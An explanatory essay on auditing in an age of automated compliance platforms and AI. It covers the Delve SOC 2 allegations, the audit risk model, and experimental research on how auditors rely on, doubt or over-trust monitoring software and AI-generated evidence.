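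Delve itself says the client receives a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. The dispute is about whether the draft already contained the test results and whether the auditors then did any testing. A shared template can explain why two reports list the same controls, and perhaps the same tests, but not why hundreds of companies would get the same results. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for a few clients and says only the auditor's signature had been added. Comparing all the final reports with the auditors' working papers would probably settle the question.

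Delve was later more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering all active customers free re-audits, and halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows. The last step implies that some automation did interact with the audits, though Kaushik did not admit fraud.

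Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. It is unclear how this fits with his earlier explanation of human error. How the files got out has little bearing on whether the auditors did their work. Delve has acknowledged that the spreadsheet and draft reports exist but accuses DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking data out of context.

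Y Combinator has since dropped Delve, according to The Tech. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients had announced moves to rival platforms. ComplianceHub, a small trade site, lists Delve as a co-defendant in a federal lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor. This does not prove the allegations, and no court, regulator or state accountancy board appears to have ruled on them. If they are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real testing, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

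### Fraud or misplaced trust?

If DeepDelver's allegations are true, people who sold automation committed fraud. Oliver, an accounting commentator, calls it "assurance fraud" on the same condition in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*. Someone who signs a report without looking at the evidence is different from an honest auditor who gradually comes to trust a dashboard too much. The problem is not automation bias, and better training would not fix it. DeepDelver also alleges that there was little automation and that most of the platform's "integrations" were just places to upload screenshots by hand, though Kaushik says it had more than 600 automated tests. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether continuous monitoring makes auditors less skilled or less skeptical.

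Alternatively, an auditor could have logged in, seen every control marked as passing, and left the template's conclusions unchanged. This would be careless reliance on the client's system rather than a knowing lie, but the final report would look exactly like one the auditor had signed without reading. Login records and working papers could distinguish the two cases.

The case is more informative about incentives. The client wants a clean report, the vendor wants a satisfied client, and the auditor wants the next referral. Only the hospital needs the tests to be real, and it may not read the report. DeepDelver says quite a few of their company's large customers never looked at its report and simply ticked a box. Under these conditions, with or without AI, a vendor and an auditor could cut corners for years before anyone noticed.

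One case cannot show how common this is. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says such practices are probably not the norm but that there is no way to tell. Peer reviewers who compare five reports at a time could produce a first estimate, at least for the firms enrolled in peer review.

### Keeping the vendor and the auditor apart

Vendors argue their platforms make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. They also have a good case that automated evidence can be more complete than screenshots. Suppose our software company says it encrypts all 30 laptops. An auditor working by hand might ask for screenshots from five of them, which employees would take on a day they choose. A platform that checks the setting on every laptop each morning would catch an employee who turned encryption off for two weeks in March. Pawlicki and Linton both welcome this use of the technology.

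This is a strong argument for using the platform, but not for letting the vendor choose or pay the auditor. The company can connect its laptops to the software and still hire an auditor the vendor has never met. Software is less useful for controls that depend on someone's attention. It can record that a manager approved the list of people with access to patient data, but not whether she read it.

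The simplest safeguard is for the client to choose the auditor and pay a fee the auditor sets. KPMG advises buyers to check whether an auditor is independent of any platform vendor it does business with, although KPMG sells these audits itself and benefits from doubts about cheaper rivals. Firms that accept referrals could also limit how many they take from any one vendor, since a firm can risk losing 10% of its work by annoying a vendor but probably not 90%.

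Auditors should also write their tests and conclusions in their own files, where the vendor cannot fill them in beforehand. They should collect some of the evidence without the platform. For example, the auditor could watch an employee export the list of users directly from the cloud provider. If the export shows 44 accounts and the dashboard shows 41, the auditor needs to find out why three are missing and has reason to trust the dashboard less.

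The audit report could state who introduced the auditor, who set the fee, and what share of the audit firm's SOC 2 work comes from that vendor. The hospital could then decide how much weight to give the opinion. This disclosure would help an honest auditor resist pressure, because the vendor would have less to gain from applying it. It would not stop an auditor who is willing to sign anything, so peer reviewers would still need to compare reports and state boards to revoke licences.

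## Do auditors test less when a client monitors itself, and are they right to?

In experiments, external auditors rely more on a client's internal auditors when the internal auditors test controls with software, and under some conditions they budget fewer hours for their own work. This is reasonable if the software catches what it should. But none of the experiments varied how well the software worked, so they can't show whether the external auditors' trust was justified.

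### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their testing with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement, an error or fraud large enough to affect readers' decisions. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk. They choose a target for audit risk and solve for detection risk, which determines how much testing they need.

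Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%. If control risk is 50%, detection risk can be 10%, since 100% × 50% × 10% = 5%. If the client then installs software that runs the supplier rule every night, and the auditor lowers control risk to 20%, detection risk can rise to 25%.

Suppose a material misstatement would leave errors in at least 2% of the year's invoices. To have no more than a 10% chance of missing every error, the auditor needs to test a random sample of 114 invoices. If the auditor accepts a 25% chance, 69 invoices are enough, which is about 40% fewer.

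| | Control risk | Detection risk | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| After, if the auditor is right about it | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| After, if it made no difference | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the audit is two and a half times as risky as the auditor intended. The auditor's files would still look fine, because 69 invoices is the right sample size for the risk recorded in them.

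If control risk fell to 5%, the formula would allow a detection risk of 100%, which means no testing. AS 2301, the PCAOB's standard on how auditors respond to risk, doesn't allow this, so a client's monitoring can reduce the external auditor's testing but can't replace it. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that auditors must look for misstatements directly in every significant account, whatever the control risk. For the most serious risks, including fraud, they must also test individual items.

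### Three experiments on reliance

Davidson, Desai and Gerard (2013), in *The Effect of Continuous Auditing on the Relationship between Internal Audit Sourcing*, ran an experiment with 142 auditors, all CPAs. The client's internal audit work was either in-house or outsourced, and either periodic or continuous. The external auditors relied more on an outsourced team than on an in-house one when the work was periodic, but this difference disappeared when it was continuous. The researchers suggest that a company could keep internal audit in-house, automate it, and save about as much on its external audit as it would by outsourcing.

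*Internal Audit Sourcing Arrangements and Reliance by External Auditors* (2011) had already found that external auditors preferred outside providers, and that this preference weakened when the provider sold the client tax services. This suggests that external auditors trusted outside providers partly because they seemed less beholden to the client. Software doesn't change who employs the in-house team. It might make the team harder to pressure, since a nightly test runs even if a vice president objects. But the same employees may choose the thresholds and clear the alerts, and the vice president can still pressure them about both.

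Malaescu and Sutton (2015), in *The Reliance of External Auditors on Internal Audit's Use of Continuous Audit*, tested whether a client's history affects how much auditors rely on its internal audit. They asked 87 experienced external auditors to consider a client whose internal audit was either traditional or continuous. The client either had or hadn't reported a material weakness (a flaw in controls serious enough to let a material misstatement through) the year before. The auditors relied more on continuous internal audit, especially when the client had reported no material weakness. They reduced the total audit budget only when the client had both a working continuous audit module and no reported weakness.

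This looks like good judgment. Auditors did not cut hours for a client that installed software if its controls had failed the year before, although they added hours at a lower rate than they would have with traditional internal audit.

Farkas and Hirsch (2016), in *The Effect of Frequency and Automation of Internal Control Testing*, studied how external auditors respond when internal auditors make a mistake. In their online experiment, 141 external auditors with an average of seven years of audit experience read about a company whose internal auditors had missed a significant control deficiency that the participants' own team found. The internal auditors were well qualified and reported directly to the board's audit committee. The participants still thought the internal auditors had done poor work and were less willing to rely on it.

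The company then adopted one of three remedies: software that tested controls in real time, software queries that internal auditors ran weekly, or weekly manual tests. Both kinds of software fully restored the external auditors' reliance, while the manual tests restored only part of it. However, less frequent testing restored more trust than continuous testing.

The researchers had expected the opposite. In Strategic Finance's *The External Auditing View from Outside*, they speculate that auditors like to see internal auditors do hands-on work, doubt that anyone could keep up with constant alerts, or find the more advanced technology intimidating. The second explanation fits the pilot at Siemens, where the main practical problem was too many alarms. The result does not necessarily contradict Malaescu and Sutton, because they compared continuous auditing with traditional auditing, and even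 a weekly test is far more frequent than the usual cycle of months.

### Were the auditors responding to accuracy or to automation?

The experiment by Farkas and Hirsch gives the clearest sign that auditors trust automation for its own sake. According to the researchers' description of the case, participants learned in its second part how the company would test its controls from then on, but saw no results from the new tests. They still fully restored their reliance when the tests were automated.

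The auditors had some reason to test less. Software that checks every payment may well find a problem that a sample missed. But the internal auditors who missed the deficiency would often write the software's queries. The software would help if they had checked too few payments, but if they had misunderstood the control, their query would contain the same misunderstanding and repeat the mistake every week.

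The external auditors also rated the internal auditors as more competent and objective when they used weekly queries than when they used real-time software. The case described the same people reporting to the same committee throughout, so the external auditors seem to have treated the testing method as evidence about the people using it. They weren't simply impressed by the most advanced technology, since they preferred the weekly queries.

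Malaescu and Sutton's participants did respond to evidence, because they changed their budgets when the client's controls had shown a weakness the year before. But an auditor could use that evidence sensibly and still know nothing about whether the new module catches improper payments.

A better experiment would describe the same software to every auditor but vary its reported detection rate. Some auditors would read that it had flagged 48 of 50 improper payments planted to test it, and others that it had flagged 30. If both groups budgeted the same hours, they would be responding to the software's presence and not its accuracy.

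### What happens in real audits

Audit files and fees can show whether auditors behave at work as they do in experiments. *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* (2005) used working papers from a Big Four firm and found that when external auditors relied more on internal audit, they did the same kind and amount of work but moved some of it from the end of the year to earlier months, when auditors usually test controls. The study is old and wasn't about continuous auditing, but it is a reason to be careful with the experiments, because an auditor can report relying heavily on internal audit and still do as much testing as before.

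*Impact of Continuous Auditing on Earnings Quality and Audit Fees* (Desai, Jacob and Tripathy, 2016) found that companies with continuous internal auditing paid significantly lower external audit fees than companies with periodic auditing. It found no significant difference in discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that researchers use as a sign of manipulation. The auditors may have cut only unnecessary work. Alternatively, accruals may be too crude a measure to show the harm from reduced testing, or well-run companies may be both cheaper to audit and more likely to adopt continuous auditing.

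The most detailed evidence comes from *Does automation improve financial reporting?* (Ashraf, 2024), which covers American listed companies from 2009 to 2019. These companies must disclose material changes to their financial controls. Ashraf searched the disclosures for terms such as "machine learning" and "automation" and found 422 companies that had automated part of their financial reporting. Most had not automated monitoring, and only 29 mentioned areas such as segregation of duties, user access or IT. One of these, Quintana Energy Services, reported in 2018 that the same person could no longer both create and post a journal entry, a restriction close to our supplier rule.

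After automating, companies had about 62% lower odds of a material weakness. This estimate compares each company with itself over time. In the raw data, automated companies had slightly more weaknesses, because both automation and reported weaknesses became more common over the decade. Some companies may also have automated to fix a weakness they already knew about, but Ashraf tested for this and reached the same conclusion.

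Ashraf's published estimates imply that audit fees were about 5% higher than expected in the first year after automation, back to the expected level by about the third year, and 16% lower by the eleventh. The last figure assumes a steady decline and is based on the earliest adopters. Audit committees also met more often at first and less often later. This is roughly what a careful auditor should do: check a new system closely, then do less once it has proved reliable.

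The material weaknesses in this study come from the external auditor's opinions, so an auditor who tests less may report fewer of them even if the client's controls have not improved. But Ashraf also found that automated companies corrected their published accounts less often and faced fewer lawsuits from investors. These outcomes depend less on how thoroughly the auditor tested, so automation probably did improve the controls.

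However, auditors may have cut back too far. Among companies that disclosed a material weakness, those that had automated years earlier saw their share prices fall more over the three days around the disclosure than other companies did. There was no such difference for recent adopters. Ashraf's explanation is that auditors and audit committees had relaxed, so problems grew larger before anyone found them. Alternatively, investors may have been more surprised by a failure at a company they thought was safe, or a mistake in software may do more damage because it affects every transaction. The comparison used only 731 disclosures, most of them from companies that had never automated, so it is much weaker evidence than the finding on material weaknesses.

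### Checking the monitor

Before lowering control risk from 50% to 20%, an auditor needs evidence that the monitoring software works, that it worked all year, and that it covered all the data.

Software is easier to test than people in one respect, because a program applies the same rule to every invoice, while a tired clerk may check the last one of the day less carefully than the first. An auditor who tests the program on April 3 can assume that it worked the same way in August if nobody changed it in between. So the auditor has to find out who can change the rule or its threshold, whether a second person approves each change, and whether former employees still have access. If these controls over changes and access are weak, a successful test in April is little evidence of how the program worked in August. Auditors call them IT general controls because they protect many programs at once.

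The auditor also needs to check that the data are complete. Suppose the software tested 41,200 payments during the year, but the bank statements show 41,260. Nobody has tested the other 60, and a thief would want any fraudulent payments to be among them. The auditor should get the total directly from the bank, because comparing the monitoring software with the accounting system that feeds it won't reveal a payment missing from both.

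Missing data can also undermine the audit risk formula, which treats the client's controls and the auditor's tests as separate chances to catch a misstatement. Suppose the auditor has correctly put control risk at 20%, but half of that risk comes from payments missing from the data feed. If the auditor samples from the same feed, the sample can't include those payments, so detection risk for them is 100%. Audit risk is then 10% from the missing payments plus 10% × 25% from everything else, or 12.5%, the same as if the software had made no difference.

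Finally, the auditor can repeat the test independently, which is called reperformance. The auditor can run the supplier rule on a separate copy of the data and compare the two lists of alerts, or plant improper payments in a test copy of the client's system and see whether the software flags them. The second method needs few cases. If the software flags 14 out of 14, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 20% of such payments. If it missed half of them, it would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of flagging all 14.

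But the planted cases have to vary. The auditor learns no more from fourteen copies of the same violation than from one, because a fixed rule will treat them all alike. A good set would include cases the software might miss, such as an employee who got her role through a domain group, a $5,000 bill split into $990 invoices, and a supplier that one employee created and another approved as a favour. The auditor also has to check what staff did about the alerts, because the control still fails if someone releases a flagged payment anyway.

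### The amended evidence standards

In June 2024 the PCAOB amended AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence, and AS 2301. The changes apply to fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, so for most companies the audit of 2026 is the first under the new rules. Part of the reason for the changes, according to the SEC notice, was that a group of investors that advises the board worried that auditors relied too much on information from the company. Inspectors had also found auditors who hadn't properly evaluated such information or the items their software had flagged.

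AS 1105 now has a paragraph on information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor. A bank statement is usually better evidence than the company's own records, but if the company received it as a file and stored it for six months, an employee could have edited it. According to a PCAOB policy statement from September 2025, auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and must then test it or the controls over it. If they test the controls, they must include any relevant IT general controls.

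The additions to AS 2301 concern what auditors do with the results of their software. When a test of individual items identifies some for investigation, the auditor must determine whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls. The auditor may sometimes investigate them as a group. For example, if 300 payments differ from their invoices only because of exchange rates, and the contracts allow for that, the auditor may not need to examine each one. If the auditor selected specific items to test, such as all invoices above $10,000, they must also consider whether the remaining invoices could contain a material misstatement, and test those too if so.

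Commenters asked the PCAOB whether an auditor has enough evidence if software checks every transaction and flags nothing. The board declined to give a general answer, but gave an example of when the evidence might not be enough. An auditor might match the quantities on every invoice to the quantities shipped and find no differences. Since both figures come from the company, the auditor might still need to look at some customers' purchase orders and payments. The same reasoning applies to a client's monitoring dashboard, where the absence of alerts shows that the company's records agree with each other but not that the recorded sales happened.

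CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California, draws a similar conclusion for private companies from the AICPA's guidance. In a 2026 article, it says that a dashboard with every item marked green isn't sufficient evidence by itself.

The PCAOB's amendments don't deal specifically with AI. According to the same article, inspectors have criticised audit firms for using their own AI tools to find unusual journal entries without recording how they calibrated the tools, what data the tools used, or how they judged the false positives. How firms approve their own tools is a separate problem from relying on a client's. One board member has warned that inspectors could ask for so much documentation that testing a sample by hand becomes easier to defend. That would be a bad result if the AI finds more errors than the sample does.

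### A log that managers can't edit

Even a careful auditor could miss a change that someone makes and then reverses. Suppose the accounts payable manager can change the threshold in the supplier rule. On Monday, March 9, she raises it from $1,000 to $10,000. During the week she creates a fake supplier and approves six of its invoices for $9,500 each, stealing $57,000. The software runs every night and reports nothing. The following Monday she sets the threshold back to $1,000.

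In December, the auditor finds the threshold set at $1,000. The auditor plants a $5,000 violation in a test copy, and the software flags it. The list of alerts for March is empty, as it would be if no violations had occurred that week. Under AS 2301, the auditor needs evidence that a control worked throughout the period in which they rely on it. But even checking the threshold on 25 random working days during the year would have left a 60% chance of missing all five days of that week.

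Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi proposed addressing this kind of problem with a black box log, a tamper-resistant record that the monitoring system would keep of its own operation and a third party would review. The log would cover the auditors' actions as well as the managers', since either group could weaken the monitoring.

In our example, the log would have entries for March 9 and March 16, each showing the time, the user, and the old and new thresholds. The reviewer would see that the manager had raised the threshold tenfold and reversed the change a week later, and would ask why. More usefully, the reviewer could rerun the rule on that week's payments with the threshold at $1,000. All six invoices would appear, and someone could then check whether the supplier had a real address. The log should also record the threshold the software used each night, in case the manager knows how to edit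 the database without using the settings page.

The log is only useful if the manager can't delete the two entries without being noticed. One way to protect it is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If anyone alters an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. An administrator with full access could recalculate them all, so the reviewer needs to receive the latest code every day and keep it somewhere the company can't reach. The administrator could still tamper with the log, but the reviewer could detect it.

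Reviewing the log of rule changes is much less work than reviewing the payments, because a company might make 40,000 payments in a year and change its monitoring rules 40 times. This partly answers the objection that someone would have to monitor the reviewer, and someone else would have to monitor that person, since each additional check is smaller than the last. A second reviewer could go through 40 changes in an afternoon.

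How often the reviewer reads the log also matters. With a yearly review, the manager has had nine months to spend the money, whereas a weekly review might let the company stop the later invoices from the same supplier. An external auditor probably can't do the weekly review, because approving or rejecting each change as it happens would make the auditor part of the client's controls. Reading the log at the end of the year is ordinary audit work. The weekly reviewer would have to be someone else, and should not report to the manager or depend on her for payment.

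The log shows changes to the monitoring but not whether the monitoring was good to begin with. If the company had set the threshold at $10,000 from the start, the manager could have stolen the same $57,000 without leaving an entry for the reviewer to question.

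## Do automated alerts make auditors less skeptical?

In experiments, auditors are less likely to pursue a warning sign when their software raises many false alarms, or when someone else built the test. They also discount good advice because AI helped produce it. Either habit can lead them to miss a real problem.

### Why most alerts are false

A hypothetical company makes 100,000 payments a year, 100 of them improper. Its auditor checks every payment with an audit data analytic, a software test that looks for unusual patterns. The test catches 95% of the improper payments and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,900 proper ones. The auditor therefore gets 95 true alerts and 1,998 false positives, so fewer than 5% of the alerts identify improper payments.

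At 15 minutes per alert, the auditor would need 523 hours, or about 13 working weeks, to investigate them all. There is a 39% chance that the first 20 alerts will all be false, and a 10% chance that the first 50 will be. After 50 false alerts in a row, the auditor might well think that the test doesn't work, even though a flagged payment is about 45 times as likely to be improper as one chosen at random.

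The test looks bad because improper payments are rare. Even if it caught all 100, fewer than 5% of its alerts would flag improper payments. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to almost a third, but this usually means raising the alert threshold, which also misses more improper payments. If the stricter test caught only 70, the auditor would save about 455 hours but miss 25 more improper payments. Whether that is a good trade depends on how large those 25 payments are.

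An auditor who tested a random sample of 60 payments would not have this problem, but only because the sample would have a 94% chance of containing no improper payments.

Serious errors are rare in real audits too, so an auditor can spend years following up warnings without finding one. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, an early version of a study published in 2021, cites research on 160 samples from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement. In the study's own experiment, 26% of the auditors said they had never detected a material misstatement, although they were experienced enough to supervise others.

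In *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey*, a review of earlier research, Li points out that auditors have to choose which anomalies to investigate because they don't have the budget for all of them. Li also suggests that testing a huge dataset may leave auditors too confident that the test missed nothing. In our example, five of the 97,907 payments that the software didn't flag are improper, and an auditor with 2,093 alerts to clear is unlikely to look for them.

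### What happens when alerts lead nowhere

In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) tested how practising auditors respond to red flags (signs of possible error or fraud) from data analytic tools with different false positive rates. The auditors were less skeptical when the rate was higher. Consistently rewarding skepticism made them more skeptical, but not when the false positive rate was high and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement. One of the researchers, McCallen (2026), still listed the study as a working paper in January.

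An auditor who investigates fewer alerts as false positives increase may be responding sensibly to the lower odds of finding an improper payment. If an auditor's time costs $200 an hour, each 15-minute check costs $50. In our example it takes about 22 checks to find one improper payment, so each costs about $1,100 to find. That is worth spending if the typical improper payment is $9,500, but not if it is $300.

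However, the auditor's costs and benefits differ from the shareholders'. An audit runs over budget and the client may be annoyed if the auditor investigates an alert and finds nothing, whereas probably nobody will ever know if the auditor ignores it.

Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) measured one of these drawbacks in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*. They asked 89 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, to rate a fictional junior called Sam. Sam noticed that a division's revenue had risen by 7% while it lost about a fifth of its employees and floor space. He did extra testing and went over budget. In one version of the case, he discovered that the division was recording revenue too early. In the other, the division had moved some work overseas and its revenue was correct.

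On a scale from −5 to +5, the seniors gave Sam an average of 3.26 when he found a misstatement and 1.65 when he didn't, although he had seen the same evidence and responded the same way in both cases. The 96 seniors in a 2016 experiment had given almost identical scores.

The researchers call the lower score a penalty, which is a little strong, since Sam still scored above zero, the rating for "met expectations." But according to *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, audit firms rank staff against their peers to decide raises and promotions, so a small difference in ratings can matter a lot.

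Brazel and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect. Some seniors saw a note in the budget file explaining why Sam had done the extra work. They were more likely to regard the overrun as a normal cost of the audit, but they did not rate him any higher. In the 2016 experiment, it had made little difference whether the junior consulted the senior first.

None of this research on ratings involved automated alerts, but full-population testing would probably make the problem worse. An auditor working by hand might have two or three suspicions in an audit. With 2,093 alerts, the auditor finds nothing in almost every investigation, as Sam does in one version.

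NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments in which Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tried to encourage skepticism by rewarding people for reasonable investigations that find nothing. In the first, 112 practising auditors read that they had already done one such investigation on the job, and half of them also read that they had been rewarded for it. The auditors who read about a reward were less likely to act on the next red flag. Their questionnaire answers suggested that they thought they had been lucky and wanted to quit while they were ahead.

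The second experiment compared 36 auditors with 52 graduate students in accounting. The auditors responded as before, but the rewarded students became more likely to follow up on a red flag. Brazel concludes that auditors learn on the job to avoid investigating. Peecher, another accounting researcher quoted by the University of Illinois, has a similar view. He says new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none, and with experience they learn to avoid false alarms but sometimes become too reluctant to raise concerns.

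In the third experiment, 71 students investigated more when they were told that their supervisor consistently supported skepticism. Consistent rewards also made practising auditors more skeptical in the false positive experiment, which suggests that this support works even on people who, unlike students, have had years of disappointing evaluations. But the rewards stopped working when most alerts were false, so a firm with a badly calibrated test probably has to fix the test first.

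### Tests that someone else built

How auditors respond to a warning may also depend on who built the test. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) gave 173 audit seniors in the Netherlands a case about a company whose sales had grown in line with its budget and its industry. Four of the five charts in the case looked normal. The fifth showed a sharp fall in the number of employees, floor space and other measures of activity, a pattern earlier research had found at companies that committed fraud.

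The researchers had one group of auditors help develop the charts. These auditors wrote down what data they would use, how many years it would cover and where they would get it. They then made one of the charts, though not the one with the red flag, and read that they had spent many hours on the work. A second group learned only that a colleague had made the charts. A third received the charts and a memo about how the colleague had developed them, and a fourth had the data but no charts. All the auditors worked with a tight budget and an approaching deadline, and all those with charts saw the same five.

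| Group | Wanted more testing | Raised the red flag with the client or their own manager |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts and a memo | 34% | 47% |
| Had no charts | No significant difference from those who inherited | 53% |

Auditors who inherited the charts were about half as likely to want more testing as those who had developed them. When asked afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many had noticed the red flag or how reliable they thought the charts were. So the auditors who inherited the charts apparently saw the problem and believed the data, but were less inclined to follow up.

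Li and colleagues attribute this to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is yours. People can develop it by controlling a thing, knowing it well or putting work into it, and it makes them feel responsible for what happens next. On a scale from 0 to 10, the developers rated their ownership of the charts at 4.74, and the inheritors rated theirs at 3.63. A statistical analysis suggested this difference explained part of the gap in testing. But participants gave these ratings after deciding whether to investigate, and deciding to pursue a chart's warning may make someone feel more attached to the chart.

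The researchers' remedy was the memo, which listed the hours that the colleague had spent choosing the sources, checking the data and making the charts. More auditors then raised the red flag, but the increase in those who wanted more testing, from 26% to 34%, could have been due to chance. The study appeared in the Journal of Accounting Research in September 2025. In NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, Brazel calls the 34% "substantially better", a stronger claim than the 2023 analysis supports.

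The memo also seems to have worked only for the more empathetic participants. Among those who scored above average on a test of empathy, 55% with the memo raised the red flag, compared with 11% without it. Among the rest, the figures were 38% and 33%. Perhaps the more empathetic auditors could imagine how much work their colleague had done. These subgroups are small, though, and the researchers had not set out to compare them.

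The group without charts provides this study's closest test of whether automation reduces skepticism. Of these auditors, 53% raised the red flag, compared with 21% of those who inherited charts from a colleague, even though charts should make an odd pattern easier to see. Auditors who had developed the charts were about as skeptical as those without charts, but spent 9 minutes examining the data rather than about 13. This suggests that auditors who help to build a test can save time without becoming less skeptical.

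Each of the two main groups had only about 35 auditors, so the headline result is roughly 19 people against 9. The true gap could be as small as 6 percentage points or as large as 50. The "developers" also spent only a few minutes on development. An auditor who has spent weeks developing a test might feel far more responsible for it, or might be tired of it. The technology was a set of charts, not AI or a nightly monitoring system.

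The result is compatible with the worry about self-review, because the developers were using their test to question the client's sales figures, not reviewing the test itself. Someone who writes the supplier rule might investigate every alert it produces and still be slow to admit that it misses people who get their roles through a domain group.

The independence rules generally stop external auditors from designing a client's monitoring system, so whenever they use its alerts, they rely on a test they didn't design. They can still build their own test and run it on a copy of the data. If psychological ownership works as the researchers think, auditors might pursue the alerts from their own test more seriously than those from the client's system, even if both flagged the same payments.

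### Checking an AI's answers

Some software gives an answer and asks a person to confirm it, instead of raising an alert. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 paid online crowdworkers. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models make.

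Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a figure was mistyped, for example with two digits swapped, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They let through more of the AI's errors than the other participants did, but they also rejected fewer of its correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66%). The extra typing made people more willing to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Extra work might similarly discourage auditors from pursuing an alert if they can dismiss it with one click but have to fill in a form to pursue it.

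Accuracy of 66% to 68% is not impressive. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure, so someone who rejected every table would have scored 57%. The study had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the AI caused.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between these people may explain the result. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong.

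The effect of having to type a correction probably applies to auditors as well as crowdworkers, since Beck and colleagues note that people answering surveys also choose the response that spares them further questions. The detection rates are less likely to apply. An auditor who specialises in emissions reporting should catch far more than 31% of the errors that depend on knowing the rules. Auditors also have their work reviewed and can lose their licence over it.

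Professional experience can reverse an effect, as it did when a reward made students more skeptical but auditors less skeptical. An experiment on crowdworkers alone would miss habits that auditors acquire from years of tight budgets and annoyed clients.

The crowdworkers also saw far more errors than an auditor normally would. More than half the scored figures were wrong, compared with one in a thousand in our payments example. Finding errors so often gave them a good reason to keep looking. An auditor who has confirmed 900 correct figures in a row may do worse, despite knowing the rules better.

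### When auditors distrust the machine

Other experiments found that auditors gave too little weight to evidence from machines. Li describes an experiment by Commerford and colleagues (2021) on complex accounting estimates, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades. Auditors received evidence that contradicted management's estimate, either from an AI system or from a human specialist. They tended to propose smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and according to Li, people are especially prone to it when a task seems subjective.

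Here, the auditors who discounted the AI's evidence ended up closer to management's figure, which auditors are supposed to question, so their distrust of the AI helped the client's managers.

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* In their experiments, highly experienced auditors assessed the discount rate that a client's managers had used to value future income. A small change in this rate can change the valuation substantially. For example, income of $1 million a year forever is worth $10 million at 10%, but $12.5 million at 8%. The managers' rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist told the auditors so. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were always the same, but in some versions the specialist had relied heavily on AI.

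Before reading the case, the auditors ranked their professional skills, and many put data analytics and IT near the bottom. They then wrote about either their strongest or their weakest skill. When the advice relied heavily on AI, those who had written about their weakest skill gave it less weight and thought the specialist less competent, while those who had written about their strongest skill did not. The researchers think AI-based advice reminds experienced auditors that their own expertise may be losing value, and that they dismiss the advice to defend themselves.

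A second experiment added a neutral group of auditors, who wrote about their commute to work, according to *Study* (Moone, 2026), a summary from the researchers' business school. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than the neutral group did, so the exercise had an effect beyond avoiding the harm of reminding people about their weaknesses.

The specialist's advice in this study was correct by design, so giving it more weight was always an improvement. In practice, some AI-based advice is wrong. An exercise that makes auditors more willing to accept good advice could also make them more willing to accept bad advice, which the experiments did not test. The exercise would be more useful if it helped auditors distinguish good advice from bad.

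### Too much trust or too little?

Distrusting software can make an auditor more skeptical or less, depending on what the software says and whether it is right.

| What the software does | If the auditor accepts it | If the auditor discounts it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a real problem | The auditor investigates | The auditor may miss the problem |
| Flags an item that is in order | The auditor wastes time | No harm |
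| Passes an item that is wrong | The auditor misses the problem | The auditor may find the problem |
| Passes an item that is in order | No harm | The auditor wastes time |

The emissions experiment is mainly about the third row, where the risk is trusting AI too much, while the experiments on AI advice are about the first row, where the risk is trusting it too little. A person who dislikes AI could therefore do well in the emissions experiment and badly in the advice experiments. In a survey by Caseware, which sells audit software, 88% of auditors thought that AI tools risked undermining professional judgment, according to Peecher and colleagues. Auditors with that view may be good at finding mistakes in an AI's work but bad at taking it seriously when it finds a mistake in the client's work.

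Avoiding effort can partly explain both errors, since accepting a clean result and dismissing an alert each save the auditor work. An auditor with a tight budget may therefore trust the software when it reports nothing and doubt it when it reports a problem. This fits the behavior of the crowdworkers who let errors through when they had to type corrections, the auditors who lost interest in alerts that were usually false, and the external auditors who relied on a client's new automated tests before seeing any results.

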